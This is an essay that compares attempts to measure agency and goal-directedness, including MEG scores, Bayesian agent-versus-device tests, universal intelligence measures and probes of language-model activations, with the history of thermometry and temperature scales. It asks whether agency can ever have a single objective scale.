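The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and all the others are extremely long, but that would mean deciding the answer in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need normative assumptions about what counts as rational, which observation can't supply. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

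This is the problem of nomic measurement again. The goal is the unknown quantity, behaviour is what we observe, and the planner is the law that connects them. Regnault made progress by rejecting thermometers that gave inconsistent readings, but the interpretation that the mouse hates cheese is consistent, and it makes the same predictions in every situation as the interpretation that the mouse wants cheese.

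Some of this ambiguity doesn't affect the amount of goal-directedness. MEG gives the same score for wanting cheese as for wanting to avoid it. But if the explanation is that the mouse wants nothing, there is no goal-directedness to measure. MEG excludes this explanation by assuming a particular model of noisy choice, and Dennett rules out the mouse that hates cheese by treating systems as rational. These assumptions are sensible, but they don't come from observed behaviour.

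### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. In their terms, a device description says directly what a system does in response to each input. An agent description says what goal the system has and predicts that it will usually take one of the best actions for that goal. An observer compares them in three steps:

1. List the possible devices and give each a prior weight, which says how plausible it is before any evidence. Each device gives some probability to the actions the system actually took. Call the weighted average of these probabilities D.
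2. Do the same for agents, with a weight for each possible goal and an allowance for mistakes. Call this average A.
3. Give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of ½ each, and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the square in front of the triangle and to its last move. Each agent had one of four goals, one per balloon. The table shows how surprising the triangle's moves were under each type of description (−log D and −log A, in nats), so lower numbers are better. A difference of 1 nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

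| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, at 92% |

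These verdicts are plausible, but the probabilities, like MEG scores, measure evidence of a goal rather than amounts of agency. The odds in favour of "agent" are about 940 to 1 for the triangle that goes straight to its balloon, and about 98,000 to 1 for the one that takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs. Orseau and colleagues explained that the second triangle's blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the poor route.

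The prior of ½ is the most visible of the observer's assumptions, but it matters only when the evidence is weak. Someone who started out 95% sure that the randomly moving triangle was an agent would end up 62% sure, instead of the 8% that a prior of ½ gives. For the triangle that runs in circles, the odds against "agent" are hundreds of millions to one, so the prior hardly matters.

The list of possible agents matters much more. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to a different one. The device score was 64.5. From the same moves, an observer who assumed that agents keep a single goal would get an agent score of 92.1 and favour "device" by about a trillion to one. An observer who allowed agents to change goals would get 30.3 and favour "agent" by about 700 trillion to one. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining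 Agency*, make this objection to intentional-stance measures in general: the verdict may vary with the level of agency that the observer assumes. They list goal-directedness, switching between goals and generating new goals as separate levels, below a fourth at which the agent itself determines its actions.

One could try to avoid the problem by listing all computable devices. Orseau and colleagues considered such a list, in which each extra bit of program length halves a device's weight. With enough observations, predictions from the list become almost as good as those of the best device on it, whatever the starting weights. But one of the devices is a general-purpose planner that can pursue any goal we give it, so every agent is also on the list of devices, with a program longer by the number of bits needed to write the planner. However long we watch, the odds in favour of "agent" can therefore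 never exceed 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion to one, if the planner takes 40 bits to write, or 8 to 1 in a programming language where it takes 3 bits.

Orseau and colleagues suggested also penalising devices for the time they take to run. This can create the opposite problem, in which everything looks like an agent, because the time agents spend planning is not penalised. To compensate, they proposed doubling the penalty on the length of the goal, but the system's behaviour does not show that doubling is the right correction. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

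### A score that depends on the programming language

A related result concerns a measure of intelligence. Shane Legg, one of Orseau's co-authors, and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to the definition of agency as a capacity to steer outcomes. Their measure averages an agent's success over all computable environments:

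intelligence(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in environment ν, and w(ν) is the environment's weight, which is larger for environments with shorter programs. Program length depends on the programming language or, formally, on the reference machine that runs the programs.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable choice of language can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Another choice can bring AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score in its own language, arbitrarily close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

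Their proof uses an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from a chosen policy. Suppose we want a high score for a program that always presses the left button. We imagine a world that behaves normally until the agent presses anything else, after which all reward stops. We then choose a programming language in which this world has a very short program, so that it gets most of the weight in the average. Always pressing left now earns a nearly optimal score, and an agent that explores other buttons scores very poorly.

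Changing the language can increase the number of mistakes an ideal predictor makes on a given sequence by at most a constant, because the predictor sees each mistake and corrects for it. But an agent that expects punishment for pressing a button never presses it, so it never finds out whether the punishment is real.

The languages in the proof are contrived, and two sensible people might well choose languages that give similar scores. But Leike and Hutter noted that nobody has found a generally accepted way to say which languages are natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a partial remedy, a "symmetric" weighting under which a policy of random actions always scores ½. Like a fixed point on a thermometer, this makes different scales agree at one point but not elsewhere.

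### A mouse with no cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It holds that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

Rajcic and Søgaard ask us to imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that doesn't contain any. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is 0 when a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This reply seems weak, since a tie at zero means only that the maze provides no evidence either way. But the example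 raises a different problem, because a mouse that sniffs at every corner and one that sleeps both score 0, although only the first seems to be looking for something. To tell them apart, we would have to put some cheese in the maze, and so measure what the mouse would do in a situation it isn't in.

Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger argument is about how precisely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. A tennis player may want just to win or to win by a certain margin. We can always add another condition to a goal, and they see no general way to decide whether the system's goal includes it.

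A calculation with MEG suggests that prediction can settle some of these questions. Suppose a mouse chooses among four corridors, one with brie, one with cheddar and two empty. If it always takes the brie, it scores 1.39 nats for the goal of getting brie and 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese. If it splits its choices equally between the brie and the cheddar, it scores 0.14 for brie and 0.69 for cheese. The narrower goal is the better predictor of the first mouse's choices, and the broader goal is the better predictor of the second's, so the level of detail isn't simply up to the observer. But a test can distinguish two goals only if they favor different choices in that test. If brie is also the softest food on offer, wanting brie and wanting soft food both score 1.39. Two observers who attributed these different goals to the mouse would then get the same score, until a test that included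 soft bread gave them different ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in one maze, where each mouse's decisions depend partly on what it expects the other to do. The simple causal models behind MEG don't allow for this, and the calculations for models that do can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits what we can measure in practice, but it doesn't make the answer subjective. Weather is also hard to calculate, but it doesn't depend on who interprets it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions.

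### Oranges and "hot"

The online contributor who compared agency with heat also thought it was like an orange, because it doesn't depend on the observer. People agree that oranges are things because oranges have rinds and contain molecules we can digest, whoever is looking. Whether something feels "hot", by contrast, depends on the nerves of the person touching it. The contributor thought people disagree about agency because the concept is unfinished. Before Darwin, naturalists also disagreed about whether dog breeds were species or varieties, though the breeds' genetic differences didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

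This doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer knows everything about the system's behaviour and still can't identify its goal. The comparison with oranges holds only if there is some further fact beyond behaviour. The contributor suggested that agents use up order in their surroundings to maintain the order they care about. But a candle flame uses up order in the wax and keeps its shape while it burns. To exclude the flame, we would have to say that it doesn't care about its shape, but we were trying to find out whether a system cares about anything.

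The comparison also concerns whether agency is real, which is a separate question from whether it comes in amounts. Oranges are real, but nobody ranks objects by how much of an orange they are. The feeling of "hot" may be the more encouraging example for measurement, because people started from that feeling and developed thermometers, even though how hot something feels depends on who touches it.

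*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends the reality of agency from within Dennett's view. It argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps even indispensable, for explaining it, this is good evidence that the system really is an agent. This is its answer to a critic who says that it is merely useful to talk as if AI systems were agents. The argument seems right, but if two interpretations explain the system equally well, it supports both, so it can't determine a score.

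### Looking inside

The four explanations of the mouse predict the same behaviour, but they suggest different mechanisms. A mouse that works out where each move leads must contain something that a mouse with fixed habits lacks. Ohmura and colleagues object to the intentional stance partly because predicting what a system does isn't the same as finding what causes it. If researchers could find the mechanism, they might not need an interpreter's assumptions to choose between explanations.

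Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness. Their definition compares two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a reward function at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it, and the second picks actions at random. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability that the first method produces it divided by the probability that the second does. A variant compares ordinary random rewards with sparse ones, which reward only a few situations and so favour policies that look far ahead. These probabilities are hard to calculate, so the classifier instead estimates which method produced a given policy. If it assigns the reward-based method a probability of 80%, the score is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

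For language models, they used activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one random token per sequence, to imitate sparse reward. The classifier learned to tell the two groups apart, and was still over 70% accurate on copies trained on a different set of problems. It also placed copies that got feedback on ten tokens per sequence between the two groups, although it wasn't trained on any such copies.

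This shows that sparse feedback leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, but not that the trace is goal-directedness, because the researchers assumed the connection between the two. In one of their own tests, which used a simple taxi-driving game with 500 possible situations, they changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers for that game rated the sabotaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were tracking something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is. They acknowledged that, outside toy examples, no established truth exists for checking such a classifier.

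Rajcic and Søgaard reported a more basic failure. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear version of this program did better than chance. They concluded that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can implement the same goal. But a network's weights determine everything it does, so we could presumably tell which task most of the networks had learned by running them on examples of both. If so, the information was in the weights and the second program failed to extract it. The study is also limited because the networks only sorted data points, which is a very minimal form of having a goal.

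Rajcic and Søgaard add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while representing only something yellow. Even a perfect reading of its brain then wouldn't tell us that it was after cheese, unless we also knew what yellow things were around it.

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated grids. They trained classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small non-linear network got 70 to 76% of squares right, while a linear one got only 39% on the grids where the non-linear one got 76%. The decoded maps were blurry, but even on the largest grids they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

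The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its own map, and 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the map. A model that goes the wrong way may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing the goal with a wrong idea of where it is. These results support the second explanation for many of the mistakes, though not decisively. On an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so some mistakes would match an imprecise map by luck. In mazes, the share of mistakes that were correct on the map fell to 37.4%. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, slightly more than on the decoded maps, which suggests that the maps miss some of what the model uses.

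The activations also contained traces of plans. After the model had reasoned about its move, a decoder predicted the next step correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could sometimes recover longer plans, getting all of the next five steps right in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But reading information from activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. When the researchers replaced activations to test this, changing a single layer of the network had no effect on the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They left the causal connection as an open problem.

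Internal evidence of this kind can separate ignorance from indifference even when both produce the same behaviour. But Arghal and colleagues knew which goal to test for, because they had put it in the prompt, and they chose what the classifier should look for. A score for all systems would also require a way to recognise the same amount of goal-directedness in a language model's activations, a mouse's brain and a bacterium's chemistry. Differences in mechanism needn't make that impossible. Heat is the motion of free molecules in a gas and the vibration of fixed atoms in a crystal, yet a gas and a crystal can have the same temperature, which we can check by putting them in contact.

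## Does agency have an equivalent of thermal equilibrium?

Contact can show whether a gas and a crystal have the same temperature because two bodies that are each in thermal equilibrium with a third are also in equilibrium with each other. Physicists call this the zeroth law of thermodynamics because they recognised its importance only after numbering the other laws.

Every thermometer relies on thermal equilibrium being transitive. If a thermometer settles at 60 °C in a pan of soup and at 60 °C in a bath, we can conclude that the soup and the bath would exchange no net heat if they touched. Many relations aren't transitive. For example, one person may get on well with two others who can't stand each other. Because thermal equilibrium is transitive, we can sort all bodies into classes and give each class one label. The direction in which heat flows then puts the labels in order, from colder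 to hotter. This order is enough for a thermoscope, but physicists needed further facts about heat to define temperature intervals and ratios.

### From labels to ratios

The conservation of energy let experimenters check De Luc's assumption that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. In the 1840s James Joule used falling weights to turn paddles in water, and found that a given amount of work always produced the same warming. Experimenters could then supply a known amount of energy and see how far a thermometer rose. De Luc was nearly right, since on the modern scale the energy that warms a kilogram of water by one degree varies by only about 1% between freezing and boiling.

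This still leaves more than one possible scale. We could define one on which warming water by one degree always takes exactly the same energy, and another on which the same is true of copper, and the two would differ slightly. Carnot's theorem provides a scale that doesn't depend on any substance.

A heat engine takes heat from a hot body, turns part of it into work and rejects the rest to a colder body. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than an ideal one, which can also run backward. Suppose an ideal engine takes in 400 J, rejects 300 J and does 100 J of work, while a second engine between the same bodies also takes in 400 J but rejects only 280 J, so it does 120 J of work. We could use 100 J of the second engine's work to run the ideal engine backward, which would take 300 J from the cold body and return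 400 J to the hot one. The hot body would end up unchanged, and the cold body would have lost 20 J, all of it turned into work. Such a machine could drive a ship on the heat of the sea alone, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out.

All ideal engines between the same two bodies therefore reject the same share of the heat, whether they run on steam, air or anything else. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this to define absolute temperature. If an ideal engine takes in 400 J and rejects 300 J, the temperatures of the two bodies are in the ratio 4:3. These ratios are also consistent with one another. If a second ideal engine takes in those 300 J and rejects 200 J to a still colder body, the temperatures of the hottest and coldest bodies must be in the ratio 2:1, and a single ideal engine between them would give the same ratio.

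Statistical mechanics explains why bodies in contact reach a common temperature. Suppose two crystals of three atoms each share six equal packets of energy. There are 28 ways to arrange the packets if the first crystal has all six, and 10 × 10 = 100 ways if each crystal has three. The packets move around at random, so an even split is more likely than finding all six in one crystal. With trillions of trillions of atoms, large departures from the most likely split practically never happen.

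Entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, multiplied by a constant. Temperature is defined by 1/T = ∂S/∂E, the entropy a body gains per extra joule. When 1 J passes from a body at 400 K to a body at 300 K, the hot body loses 1/400 J/K of entropy and the cold one gains 1/300 J/K. Total entropy rises, and energy keeps flowing until one more joule would change the entropy of both bodies by the same amount.

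In this explanation, the bodies exchange something conserved, and some total rises until further exchange would no longer increase it. An equivalent of thermal equilibrium for agency would probably need counterparts of both the conserved quantity and the total.

### Is β a temperature?

The most obvious candidate is β, the rationality parameter in models of noisy choice, which researchers often call an inverse temperature. The name comes from a shared formula. In physics, a small system in contact with a large body at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. In a model of noisy choice, the probability of an option x is

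p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(βU(x))

where p₀ is what the agent would do by default and U is its utility function. So β takes the place of 1/kT, and utility takes the place of energy with the sign reversed.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, gave a reason for the resemblance. An antelope that considered every possible escape route would be eaten before it chose one, so a real decision-maker has to weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of finding it. They assumed that this cost depends only on probabilities, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that it costs more to reach a less probable result. The cost must then be proportional to information, with 1/β as the price per nat, and the agent maximises

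expected utility − (1/β) × (information needed to move from p₀ to p)

If β is 0, the agent keeps to its default. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best option. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018) describes β as an agent's degree of rationality, because an agent with a large β can carry out a demanding search for a better policy.

But the value of β depends on the units of utility. The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the cheese. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the formula gives those odds as e^(2β), so β is 0.69. If we count the same outcomes as +2 and −2, the odds are e^(4β) and β is 0.35. MacDermott and colleagues pointed out that both combinations of utilities and β describe the same policy. Ortega and Braun proved more generally that we can assign an agent a different β without changing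 its behaviour, provided we change its utility function to match.

Temperature doesn't have this freedom. If we doubled the energy of every state of a gas and kept the probabilities the same, the temperature would double, and a thermometer would show it. Physicists can measure the energies separately, in joules, but we can't separately measure how much the mouse likes cheese.

Measuring the energy of deciding in joules may not fix the unit, because the energy needed per bit differs from device to device, whereas Boltzmann's constant is the same for every body. Ortega and Braun considered a molecule that may be in either half of a box, a coin that may show heads or tails, a door that may be open or closed, and a train that may face north or south. If both states are equally likely, putting any of these into a chosen state fixes one bit, but turning a train around takes far more energy than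 pushing a molecule across a box.

Another way to fix the unit is to count how many options the agent considers. Ortega and Braun showed that β behaves like the number of random draws an agent makes before keeping the best one. A mouse that drew one of its two directions at random would find the cheese half the time. With the best of two draws it would succeed 75% of the time, and with the best of three 87.5%, so the 80% mouse is somewhere between two draws and three. This number doesn't change when we rescale the utility, but it does depend on what the agent draws from. Counting draws would rank a beginner who considers ten chess moves above a master who considers three, even if the master's three are all good and the beginner misses all of them.

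A cup of tea at equilibrium has the same temperature throughout, but an agent needn't have a single β, even if we could agree on a unit. Ortega and Braun allow a different β at every decision in a sequence, since an agent can think hard about one choice and very little about the next. They also note that adding an option may change β.

### What happens when two agents meet

If β were like 1/T, agents in contact should move toward a common value. The usual models of interaction contain nothing that would make this happen. Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, gave each player in a game its own β and proved that an equilibrium exists for any set of values that aren't negative. (In this sense, players are in equilibrium if each one's choices are the noisy best response to the others'.)

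Suppose two friends who can't contact each other choose every week between a café and a park. Each gets 2 if both go to the café, 1 if both go to the park and 0 if they miss each other. One friend has a β of 2 and the other a β of 0.5. Their choices settle with the first going to the café in about 90% of weeks and the second in about 70%. They could go on like this for years without either β changing.

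A careless player may learn from a careful one, but skill isn't conserved in the way energy is. A grandmaster who teaches a beginner doesn't get worse at chess, whereas a hot body loses exactly as much energy as the cold body it warms gains.

We can invent an interaction in which β does equalise. Suppose someone owns two programs and must divide a fixed budget of information processing between them. To maximise total utility, she should move processing to whichever program gains more from an extra nat, until the gains are equal. In Ortega and Braun's formula that gain is 1/β, so both programs end up with the same β. This has both features of thermal equilibrium, since the budget is conserved and total utility rises to a maximum.

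The comparison requires a common unit for the two programs' utilities, and someone has to choose it. An equal β also doesn't imply equal goal-directedness, because programs that trade utility against information processing at the same rate can still process very different amounts of information. With a common β of 0.69, a program choosing between utilities of +1 and −1 chooses correctly 80% of the time, while one choosing between +10 and −10 makes a mistake about once in a million choices. Their MEG scores would be 0.28 bits and almost exactly 1 bit.

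### Prices that even out

Markets are a more realistic case of the same kind. *Classical thermodynamics and economic general equilibrium theory* (Smith and Foley, 2008) compares the laws of thermodynamics with the axioms of exchange. A trader's offer price is the most she would give for a little more of some good. When two traders meet, their holdings stay the same if and only if their offer prices are equal, which corresponds to the zeroth law. Trade moves goods without creating or destroying them, which corresponds to the conservation of energy. Nobody voluntarily accepts a trade that leaves them worse off, which gives exchange a direction, as the second law does for heat.

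Suppose Ann's offer price for an apple, in dollars, is 30 divided by the number of apples she has, and Ben's is 10 divided by the number he has. Ann starts with 10 apples and would pay about $3 for another. Ben starts with 30 and would sell one for about 33 cents. They trade until Ann has 30 apples, Ben has 10 and both offer prices are $1. A dealer who bought each apple from Ben at the lowest price he would accept, and sold it to Ann at the highest price she would pay, could make about $22 in total. An ideal engine extracts work from two bodies in much the same way until their temperatures are equal.

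Smith and Foley showed that the correspondence is exact only in economies where everyone's utility rises linearly with the amount of some good, such as money. Ann's wealth then doesn't affect her offer price for apples. In other economies, the final price can depend on the order in which people trade. Utility also generally can't be measured directly, although offer prices can.

Within these limits, the analogy with heat is sound, but it tells us very little about the traders' agency. We could replace Ann with a short program that counts its apples, divides 30 by the result and bids that amount. Ben would notice no difference, and the price would still settle at $1. Whether the traders are people, companies or programs, a common price shows only that neither can gain from further exchange. It doesn't measure how well they plan, how many goals they have or how consistently they pursue them.

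Smith and Foley describe a 1982 attempt to copy the gas law into economics, with an invented quantity called "productive content" in place of temperature. They objected that nobody could measure it, even in principle, whereas temperature is the most measurable quantity in thermodynamics. A formula that included agency without a way to measure it would have the same defect.

### What control costs

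Physics places limits on anything that steers, whatever its design. Under Landauer's principle, for example, resetting one bit of any memory at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of work, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J at room temperature. The same minimum applies to using a piston to push a molecule that may be anywhere in a box into the left half, which compresses a one-molecule gas to half its volume.

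This limit applies equally to a thermostat, a bacterium and a chess computer, but it doesn't rank them by agency. Two programs can erase the same number of bits while one plays brilliant chess and the other plays random moves. Neither wasting energy nor using it efficiently gives a device more agency.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a limit that is closer to what agents do. They measured control by how much it reduces the entropy of a system, meaning the uncertainty about its state, and compared controllers that observe the system with controllers that act blindly:

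reduction with observation ≤ greatest reduction without observation + information gathered

A lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. If the controller has no sensor, neither action helps, because the lamp will still be on half the time. With a perfect sensor, it gathers one bit of information and can make sure the lamp ends up on, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is right only 80% of the time, it provides about 0.28 bits. The controller can then get the lamp on 80% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty by the same amount.

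*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* traces the idea to James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a "demon" that reduces the entropy of a gas by using what it knows about individual molecules. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the theory from entropy to a broad class of cost functions, and applies information theory to reducing the drag of a turbulent flow. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a related limit in living cells, where the number of signalling events restricts how steady a cell can keep its stock of a molecule.

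The amount of uncertainty a controller removes does not seem to give a scale of agency. A controller that always turns the lamp off when its owner wants it on also removes one bit, as does a bolt that forces the switch into one position without observing anything. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, though they considered the ability to limit it a prerequisite. Rating controllers by the fraction of their information they use would give the lamp controller full marks for its single bit, and a lower score to a power station's control system that gathers millions of bits and ignores a few.

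The bound describes the system under control more than the controller. If the uncertainty about a system's position doubles at every step, as it does in some chaotic systems, any controller that can only choose among such chaotic motions needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty growing. If the uncertainty quadruples, the controller needs at least two. Carnot's theorem similarly limits every engine, but the scale that Kelvin built on it ranks the bodies that an engine runs between, not the engines. Touchette and Lloyd's bound might help measure how difficult some control tasks are, which an agency scale would need, but it wouldn't show which agents can handle the hardest ones.

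### Temperature away from equilibrium

One could reply that this search holds agency to a standard that temperature doesn't always meet. As Smith and Foley note, systems out of equilibrium generally have no well-defined temperature. In a fluorescent tube, for example, the electrons and atoms have different temperatures. Even a single kind of particle may not have a single temperature. In the solar wind, a thin stream of particles from the Sun, collisions are so rare that the protons can have one temperature along the magnetic field and another across it. Definitions of temperature that agree in a cup of tea can also give different values out of equilibrium. In still water, we can calculate the temperature from how much a plastic bead jitters. Swimming bacteria make the bead jitter more, so the same calculation gives a higher temperature than a thermometer shows.

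Living agents are always out of equilibrium in some respects. A bacterium in complete equilibrium with its surroundings would be dead. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes work that treats autonomous agents as systems far from equilibrium that actively maintain themselves. If this reply is right, we should expect several conflicting measures of agency for the same reason we find several conflicting temperatures in the solar wind.

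The reply shows that a quantity can be scientifically respectable without having a unique value everywhere. But physicists established the temperature scale using systems at equilibrium, such as ice water, steam and well-stirred baths, and could then say how far other systems depart from equilibrium. Agency has no such set of easy cases in which all reasonable measures agree. Living systems can also have a temperature. A bacterium is far from chemical equilibrium with the surrounding water but has practically the same temperature.

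Memory seems to be a more serious obstacle. Smith and Foley state the zeroth law only for systems whose response to contact depends on their present state variables, such as energy and volume, and not on how they got there. Some physical systems fail this condition, including certain disordered magnets and piles of grain. So do agents that learn and, over generations, organisms that evolve. A pebble and a colony of *E. coli* can both be warmed to 37 °C, but Horibe and Suzuki describe how the bacteria also turn down their genes for respiration, in anticipation of the loss of oxygen that usually follows warming. If warming stops being a reliable sign of oxygen loss, the bacteria can evolve a weaker link between warming and these genes. The effect of the same contact therefore depends on the bacteria's evolutionary history, which can't be determined from their energy and volume.

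### Scales without conservation

Not every scale depends on a conservation law. Temperature isn't conserved, and neither is length. When we stretch a rubber band, nothing else has to get shorter. Yet length has had a ratio scale for thousands of years, because we can lay two rods side by side to compare them and place rods end to end to add their lengths. If two rods each match a third, they match each other, which does for length what the zeroth law does for temperature.

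So agency might need only a suitable way of comparing agents. Chess already has one in physicist Arpad Elo's rating system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting draws as half, which is equivalent to odds of about 3.2 to 1. If A is 200 points ahead of B, and B is 200 points ahead of C, the odds multiply to 10 to 1, and A should score about 91% against C. This prediction is testable, and the odds multiply much as the ratios from Carnot's engines do. The players don't need to exchange a conserved quantity for the comparison to work.

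The prediction would fail if A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, because no set of ratings could describe all three results. Ratings work fairly well for chess because strong players tend to be strong against everyone, which we could learn only from the results of games. A bacterium and a thermostat have no game in common, so we can't collect results to find out whether a similar regularity holds for them. We could invent a contest, but its rules would decide how much sensing, speed or physical effect counted.

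Agency is also hard to add up. Two one-metre rods placed end to end are always two metres long, but a group's agency depends on how its members combine their decisions. The countries that Jørgensen and colleagues simulated behaved like single agents under some voting methods but not others, so the members' individual scores alone couldn't have determined the group's score.

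## Can repeated refinement end in something other than one scale?

A sceptic in 1750 could have made much the same case against temperature. Thermometers disagreed, nobody knew what heat was, and even the fixed points varied. Someone who hopes for a single scale of agency can therefore reply that such difficulties are typical of the early stages of measurement. How good this reply is depends on which difficulties agency and temperature share, and on what happened to other concepts that began in a similar state.

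### Two boiling points

In the 1750s George Adams, an instrument maker to King George III, built a thermometer with two boiling points marked on its frame, one at about 204 °F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212 °F, where it "boyles vehemently". In *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, Chang (2007) traced the idea of two boiling points to Isaac Newton and showed that the boiling temperature of water varies even at constant air pressure.

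In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to settle the fixed points of thermometers. One member, De Luc, had already tried to find the temperature of "true" boiling by shaking a flask of water for four weeks to remove the dissolved air. The airless water reached 112.2 °C and then boiled explosively. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that ordinary water boiled at 100 °C in a metal vessel and at 101.2 °C in a glass one, and in 1869 Georg Krebs kept water liquid up to an estimated 200 °C. Chang repeated some of these experiments in 2004 and 2007. Changing the vessel made a difference of about 3 degrees, and water without dissolved air reached 108 or 109 °C before it exploded. Chang pointed out that the early experimenters made these discoveries with thermometers whose makers had assumed that water always boils at 100 °C.

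It also wasn't clear that hot and cold were two ends of one scale. Around 1790 Marc-Auguste Pictet, in Geneva, set up two curved metal mirrors facing each other, with a thermometer at the focus of one and a flask of snow at the focus of the other. The thermometer fell at once, as if the mirrors had focused rays of cold. If cold was distinct from heat, a body might have had a separate amount of each. Pictet's colleague Pierre Prévost explained the result with heat alone. Every object, including the thermometer, gives off heat as radiation. The mirrors made the thermometer exchange radiation mainly with the snow, which returned less than it received. Count Rumford was still defending rays of cold more than ten years later.

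### What temperature had in its favour

Measuring temperature once posed several of the same difficulties as measuring agency. Thermometers disagreed, researchers could test them only with circular arguments, the standards varied with conditions, and the word "temperature" might have referred to more than one quantity.

But these difficulties were milder in some ways than those of measuring agency. Apart from experiments designed to produce extremes, the boiling point varied by a few degrees in a hundred, whereas recording a mouse's moves in four directions instead of two can double its MEG score. Experimenters could also fix the problem by holding the thermometer in the steam above the water, at standard air pressure, because the steam's temperature was steadier. Granados Mateo notes that they had some luck here, because dust and dissolved air keep ordinary water from behaving as strangely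 as De Luc's did. Researchers who measure agency can likewise prescribe conditions, such as a fixed list of tasks, but no list is known to be better than the others in the way that steam was better than boiling water.

Early thermometers also mostly agreed about order. Two of them might read 44 and 50 degrees in the same bath, but they seldom disagreed about which of two baths was hotter. Users could also move a thermometer from a bath to a pan of soup without first deciding on the soup's purpose, whereas a researcher who wants to compute MEG has to propose a goal and a list of options for each new system.

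In *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black described leaving a thousand different materials, such as metals, cork, feathers and water, in a closed room without a fire. After some hours, they reach thermal equilibrium, and a thermometer gives the same reading in all of them. Black thought that nobody could have predicted this from what they knew of the materials, and that "we owe the discovery entirely to the thermometer." Agents may also share a regularity that researchers need better instruments to find. But a fairly crude thermometer was enough to reveal thermal equilibrium, because it only had to return to the same mark in each material. The measures of agency available so far have revealed nothing similar.

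### The concepts that nobody writes about

Arguing from the success of temperature also has a selection problem, since people study temperature's history largely because it succeeded. Suppose 100 concepts started out as vague as temperature, with conflicting instruments, and 5 of them ended up with a single scale. The histories of those 5 would all show a discouraging start followed by success, but the other 95 would have had discouraging starts too. Learning that agency has had a discouraging start would therefore leave its chances of ending up with a single scale at 5 in 100.

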